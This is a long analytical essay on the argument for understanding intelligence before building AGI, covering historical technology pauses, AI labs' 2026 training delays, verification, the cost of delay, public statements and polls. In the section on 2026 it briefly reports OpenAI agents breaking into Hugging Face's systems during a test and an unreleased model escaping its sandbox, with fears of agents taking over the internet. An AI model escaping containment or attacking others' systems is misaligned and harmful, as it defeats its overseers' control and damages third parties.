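Grace also argues that people often hold back valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She notes that countries with very different cultures have barely pursued genetic changes to humans, apparently without an explicit agreement. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

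She thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. This is a good example of neglect, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because companies are far from neglecting AI.

The Asilomar conference is a closer precedent. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

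Biologists in 1974 worked mostly in universities and depended on public grants, so the agencies that funded them could enforce the rules. They had no customers waiting for a product. They were waiting for agreed ways to keep microbes inside the laboratory, not for an understanding of genetics. Asilomar therefore supports a short delay with a practical goal much better than the most demanding version of the understanding-first argument.

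Limits on human cloning have lasted longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child, and nobody has confirmed that a cloned baby exists. But few people want to clone a baby, and a country that secretly cloned its best scientists would have to wait more than twenty years for the copies to grow up, which would give its rivals plenty of time to notice. A government that gained a lead in AI might be able to use it within months.

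### What the companies did in 2026

Until 2026 the race objection was mostly a prediction. That year, two of the leading companies delayed some of their own work.

| Company | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
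| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, until it was confident of further safeguards |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's pauses followed an accident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

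Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. People were already talking about "pacing the frontier", the name of an open letter from July. A letter can show rivals that others want to slow down, but it does not stop any company from moving ahead of the others.

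*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 11 September 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so its motives for slowing down may have been mixed.

A day later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress across the industry, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace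 within nine hours that day.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He says calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, but he thinks today's models are worth studying closely.

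This is a case for understanding AI before building much more of it. The extra year or two would be spent studying AI systems. That is far less time than the decades that a cell-by-cell account of the brain would probably take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

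### Whether the rivals followed

Companies copied one another's promises more readily than their pauses. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI then promised the same. But each company chose the dates of its own pauses, and I know of no leading developer that agreed to stop a particular kind of training for as long as a rival did.

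On 30 November OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Amodei had said that holding back Mythos probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. Both companies have an interest in making their sacrifices sound large, but their accounts fit the model, in which a leader gives up some of its lead for safety.

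Anthropic's latest delay, a six-week pause in pretraining, is harder to judge. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and was not reacting to an incident. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader replied that Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and moved to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

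Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic released new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later, so customers and investors saw little sign of a pause. The newsletter accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is fairly good evidence that the delay is real, but not that Anthropic gave up much by waiting.

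The pauses of 2026 disprove the strongest form of the race objection, that competition prevents any leading developer from pausing any of its work, but they are weak evidence that one could stop for years.

### What governments did

A government could solve part of the problem by making every company in its territory wait. The Associated Press reports that Amodei wants the US government to consider antitrust waivers, because competitors that agree to slow down together could otherwise be breaking the law. He has since proposed legislation that includes limits on the pace of AI.

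President Trump has shown little interest in slowing down. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). Days later he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

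In September the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a continuing dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It might stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country can build.

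Rivals have sometimes accepted real limits shortly after agreeing to set up a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to theirs in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

The 1963 treaty banned the nuclear tests that each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. An agreement to delay AGI would face a similar difficulty, because the most important work happens inside computers, where it is hard to detect from outside.

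Amodei proposes embedding evaluators within companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company trains its models as it says it does. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who had seen Anthropic's training schedule in October could have answered much of the newsletter's complaint.

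But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The problem would be much worse between hostile states, since each would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing its methods.

OpenAI has chosen to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Outsiders can compare the results, and OpenAI suggests using the measure to set thresholds that a developer may pass only after showing that it has adequate safeguards. Rivals would learn how capable OpenAI's models are, but not how carefully it builds them. In the race model, more information about capability can increase the danger, so companies would do better to open their safety work to inspection as well.

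Inspectors checking that countries were keeping to a halt would probably start with hardware. Satellites can spot very large data centres, and few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could try to count the chips. Telling what the chips are doing is harder, because the same equipment can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Better training methods would also let anyone cheating achieve more with fewer chips each year. Inspectors could therefore check a short halt to the largest training runs with more confidence than a thirty-year ban on AGI.

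### How much time a lead provides

If China will not agree to wait, the United States can wait only as long as its lead allows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-week delay would use up roughly a fifth of that lead.

Chinese developers might not be able to catch up if US companies slowed down. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They can train on the answers of US models, copy methods that US companies have already tested, and sometimes steal secrets. Without this help, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If US companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting how much computing power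 US companies use would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

This weakens the assumption that AGI would arrive at about the same time whether or not the leader waited, but only while the followers depend on the leader. A long pause would give them both time and a reason to manage without it. The Indian Express reports that Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent the theft of models. Such measures could lengthen the lead, but they might also increase the hostility that makes a race dangerous.

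In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks even a lead of this size is far too short. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

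Grace also argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Neither government has done anything like this yet. But if both believe that losing control of AI would be a disaster for them too, neither has to persuade the other to act against its own interests.

### What waiting costs

Even a delay that every country observed would harm people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, each year of delay could lead to millions of deaths that AI would have prevented.

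About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. The rough calculation below counts only people alive today and assumes, as an extreme case, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths. Even then, a delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than the amounts shown.

| Length of delay | Deaths that AI would have prevented, at most | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
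|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| Two years | 120 million | 1.5 percentage points |
| Thirty years | 1.8 billion | 22 percentage points |

The real thresholds are lower, because no technology would prevent every death and because doctors and scientists could keep using existing AI systems during a pause. Someone who counts future generations would accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. But the table shows why a person could support Amodei's year or two and reject waiting several decades for brain science, without thinking that human extinction matters any less.

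Delays can also outlast their reasons. Grace says US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those people a vaccine would have saved. Officials who lift a ban too early will probably get the blame for any accident, but few people blame them for the deaths a long ban allows.

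A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips, they will have far more computing power when the pause ends. If the amount available doubled every year, it would be eight times as large after three years, and developers could make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in stages. Researchers would then have less chance to find problems in moderately powerful systems before they faced very powerful ones.

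The jump might be smaller than it sounds, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training, although they would still need many to serve customers. Governments could reduce the problem by limiting new data centres during the pause, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs afterwards.

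## How the argument is made in public

In public, the understanding-first argument usually takes the form of a question laypeople ask about building a mind. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Programming Hate Into AI Will Be Controversial, But Possibly Necessary* (2015), the writer reports hearing this question from the public more than any other about AI. The writer calls it prudent and expects that figuring out the brain will take a long time. But the headline is about which emotions to program into AI, so the writer evidently did not plan to wait until the brain was understood.

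People who give advice on the question disagree about what humanity has to understand. Many of them do not ask anyone to stop building AI.

### Columnists, politicians and scientists

Martin LeFevre, who writes about philosophy and meditation for the Californian news site Davis Vanguard, makes the argument more directly than most. In his March 2026 column, *What AI Can Never Do Is What Human Beings Must Now Do*, he argues that people need "an adequate level of self-understanding" if they want to stay in charge of AI. He thinks even the cleverest AI developers act stupidly because they do not know their own minds. The self-understanding he wants would come from each person setting aside time every day to watch their own thoughts until they fall silent, not from neuroscience.

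LeFevre thinks that it is too late to halt AI and that governments cannot regulate it while democracy and the international order are breaking down. He therefore wants people to understand themselves quickly, while AI keeps advancing. But someone who understands their own mind still has no say over what a company trains in its data centre, and LeFevre does not explain how self-understanding would give people control over machines.

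Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, made a more political version of the argument in "How the Enlightenment Ends", published in *The Atlantic* in June 2018. He thought human society was unprepared for AI, philosophically and in every other way. The Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas, which the printing press then spread. With AI, he argued, the powerful technology had come first and still lacked a philosophy to guide it. He suggested that the US government consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers, but he did not ask developers to stop while it met.

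Legislators tend to worry about ignorance of AI rather than of human intelligence. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI and that this might not stop them from regulating it badly.

Consciousness researchers have come closer to raising the layperson's question. In April 2023 the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science published an open letter calling for faster research on consciousness, partly because people will need to know whether AI systems are conscious. The association did not call for AI development to slow down.

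The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks misunderstanding people is already doing harm. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she objects to calling AI "superhuman" when it lacks conscious self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. She says the word hides what people most value about being human. At a conference in 2023, she raised this objection with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often uses the word. She agrees with him that governments urgently need to control AI better, but she thinks they can do so without calling it superhuman.

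O'Connor similarly fears that people will start to judge themselves as if they were machines. One of her examples is the chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, who spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment. If she and Vallor are right, a better understanding of people would be useful now, whatever happens to AGI.

### The Vatican's account of intelligence

Two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long comparison of human and artificial intelligence, in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. It describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and moral life. Following Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, reasoning step by step. In the Vatican's view, AI has "intelligence" only in the sense that it performs tasks, and people should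 see it as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

The Vatican accepts part of the understanding-first argument. It repeats Pope Francis's view that human responsibility, values and conscience must grow in proportion to the power of technology, and it calls wisdom the gift humanity needs most in dealing with AI. But it encourages scientific progress in general and does not tell developers to wait for that wisdom. Because AI's effects are often hard to predict at the start, it wants governments, companies and families to respond as those effects become clear. One of its firmest demands is a ban on using weapons that pick and strike targets without human intervention.

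The Vatican does not say whether understanding human intelligence should come before building AI, perhaps because it does not treat the human mind mainly as an unsolved scientific problem. It believes that Scripture and Christian philosophy already provide much of the account that matters, and that people often fail to live by it, a problem that a complete map of the brain would not help solve.

The Catholic magazine Commonweal observes that the world's press focused on the Vatican document's call for ethical oversight and regulation, although much of the document is about what human beings are. Most people who heard about it through the news therefore probably missed the part closest to the argument that we should understand human intelligence before building artificial intelligence.

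### The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public calls for delay come from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. On 22 March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

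The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and it warned that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control the new systems. Its concern was our poor understanding of AI rather than of human intelligence. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer announced a six-month pause in response.

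The institute's second call was the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October. In a single sentence, the Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

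Neither condition requires anyone to understand human intelligence. Scientists could meet the first by learning more about AI without learning anything new about people. If Byrnes is right that a safe design needs a theory of human drives, some brain research would help meet that condition, but the Statement doesn't specify a method. The second is about consent, and people can consent to something without understanding it or how their own minds work.

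Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement has no end date. It also does not restrict most AI, whereas the letter covered every system above a certain level. The narrower scope makes it much easier for people who like today's AI to sign, but somebody would have to decide when a system in development counted as superintelligence. The Statement also does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or which country's public has to agree.

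The early signatories included more than 1,000 experts and public figures, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The number of signatories later passed 50,000, as reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015.

The signatories do not all seem to want the same thing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal would require adequate safety measures and is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists can never meet the first condition and the prohibition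 is permanent. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, warns that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens the foundations of our common humanity. Harari also signed, though he has elsewhere asked for more trust between people first. Signing the Statement is consistent with the understanding-first argument but does not show that a signatory holds it.

In March 2026 a coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control.

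| Statement | What to understand | Who should understand it | Before what step | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger, essay, June 2018 | What AI will do to human reason and society | Developers, officials and philosophers | None named | A commission considers it |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | How to make powerful AI safe | Laboratories and outside experts | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A pause of at least six months |
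| Consciousness researchers, open letter, April 2023 | Consciousness | Scientists, AI companies and the public | None named | Faster research on consciousness |
| Vallor, essay, May 2024 | What people have that AI lacks | AI researchers and the public | None named | Better control of existing AI |
| Vatican, religious note, January 2025 | What a human person is | Everyone who builds or uses AI | None named | People judge each use of AI |
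| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | How to build it safely and controllably | Scientists, with public consent | Developing superintelligence | A prohibition, while other AI continues |
| LeFevre, column, March 2026 | One's own mind | Enough individuals | AI escaping human control | Daily attention to one's thoughts |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Whether people can control the system | Independent reviewers | Developing highly autonomous AI | No designs that resist shutdown or copy themselves |

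Three of the statements about understanding AI name a step that developers must not take yet. Of the statements about understanding people, only LeFevre's names such a step, and he does not think anyone can delay it.

### Whether the debate has changed

The table could suggest a shift from "understand ourselves first" to "understand the AI first". The earliest example is about humanity's lack of a philosophy, and two of the three most recent are about whether people can control AI. A plausible reason for such a shift is that in 2015 the obvious mystery was how anyone could build a mind at all, while after ChatGPT people could use a system that its developers could not fully explain.

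Eight hand-picked examples are far too few to show this, and some do not fit. LeFevre and the Vatican were still writing about human self-knowledge in 2025 and 2026. In January 2015, long before ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, that asked for research to make AI systems do what people want.

Public statements seem to differ more by kind than by year. AI researchers help write open letters about AI, and they ask for what they know how to study, while philosophers and churches write about human nature in any decade. Finding a real change would require comparing the same kind of text over time, such as every reader's letter about AI in one newspaper since 2015.

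### What polls measure

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the exact answers. The table compares that poll with Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and two polls from the Future of Life Institute. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the sample for the institute's first poll, and the institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes the second.

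| Pollster and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When to develop superintelligence | 64% say not until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | The speed at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
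| Future of Life Institute, 19–20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | A choice between opposing statements | 69% want superintelligence prohibited for now |
| CBS News, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Whether to slow or stop AI | More want it slowed than stopped |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | The speed at which AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

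Polling seven months apart, Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share of people worried about the speed of AI development. Pew reported that 16 per cent were not sure, while almost nobody was undecided in the AP-NORC poll, so people without a firm view probably tend to call the speed about right when they have to choose. The concern looks fairly solid. It is stronger among Democrats, 76 per cent of whom told AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

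The Future of Life Institute's polls warrant more caution, because the institute was campaigning for the policy it asked about. Only 5 per cent of people in its 2025 poll supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from this that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone can reject the status quo because they want safety rules, and still want American companies to build superintelligence first.

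None of these results measures support for understanding human intelligence first, and the reasons people give are mostly about other things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

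The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The share of respondents who saw a high risk was 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent for many jobs disappearing, 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33 per cent for human extinction. The worry about decision-making is the closest to the argument that we should understand human intelligence before building AI, but a person can fear what AI will do to human minds without thinking we must understand those minds first.

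To test support for the argument directly, a pollster could ask a random half of a sample whether AGI should wait until scientists agree that it is safe, and the other half whether it should wait until scientists understand the human mind. Many people in each half might say yes, so a follow-up question would have to ask whether they would still wait for scientists to understand the mind once scientists agreed that AGI was safe.

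### Two recurring confusions

The question "How can we build a mind when we don't understand our own?" can mean that building one is impossible, or that it is reckless. People often treat evidence about one claim as evidence about the other. A scientist who says the brain is still a mystery may leave an audience thinking that AI cannot work. An engineer who points to a working chatbot may think this answers the worry about recklessness.

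The same ignorance can support the opposite advice. The astronomer Janna Levin, who led the 2017 panel, said that "we don't really understand the human mind", and Robitzski treats this as a reason not to copy the human mind. Skeptic's *Why should we pursue human intelligence with artificial intelligence* goes further and asks whether AI designers should aim at human intelligence at all. Neither argument shows that building a different kind of mind is safe.

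The other confusion is over the word "we". In "we do not understand ourselves, so we should wait", the first "we" means everybody, or perhaps scientists, while the second means a few companies and the governments that could restrain them. Those companies do not act together. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Theusch told the Associated Press that he had no way to control where AI goes, and neither does nearly anyone else who answers a poll.

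Campaigners make the same mistake when they speak for the whole species. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complained that no AI developer had asked humanity whether superintelligence was acceptable and added, "We did", though the institute had asked only 2,000 adults in the United States. The 2023 letter was more careful, because it specified which laboratories should pause and what governments should do if they refused.
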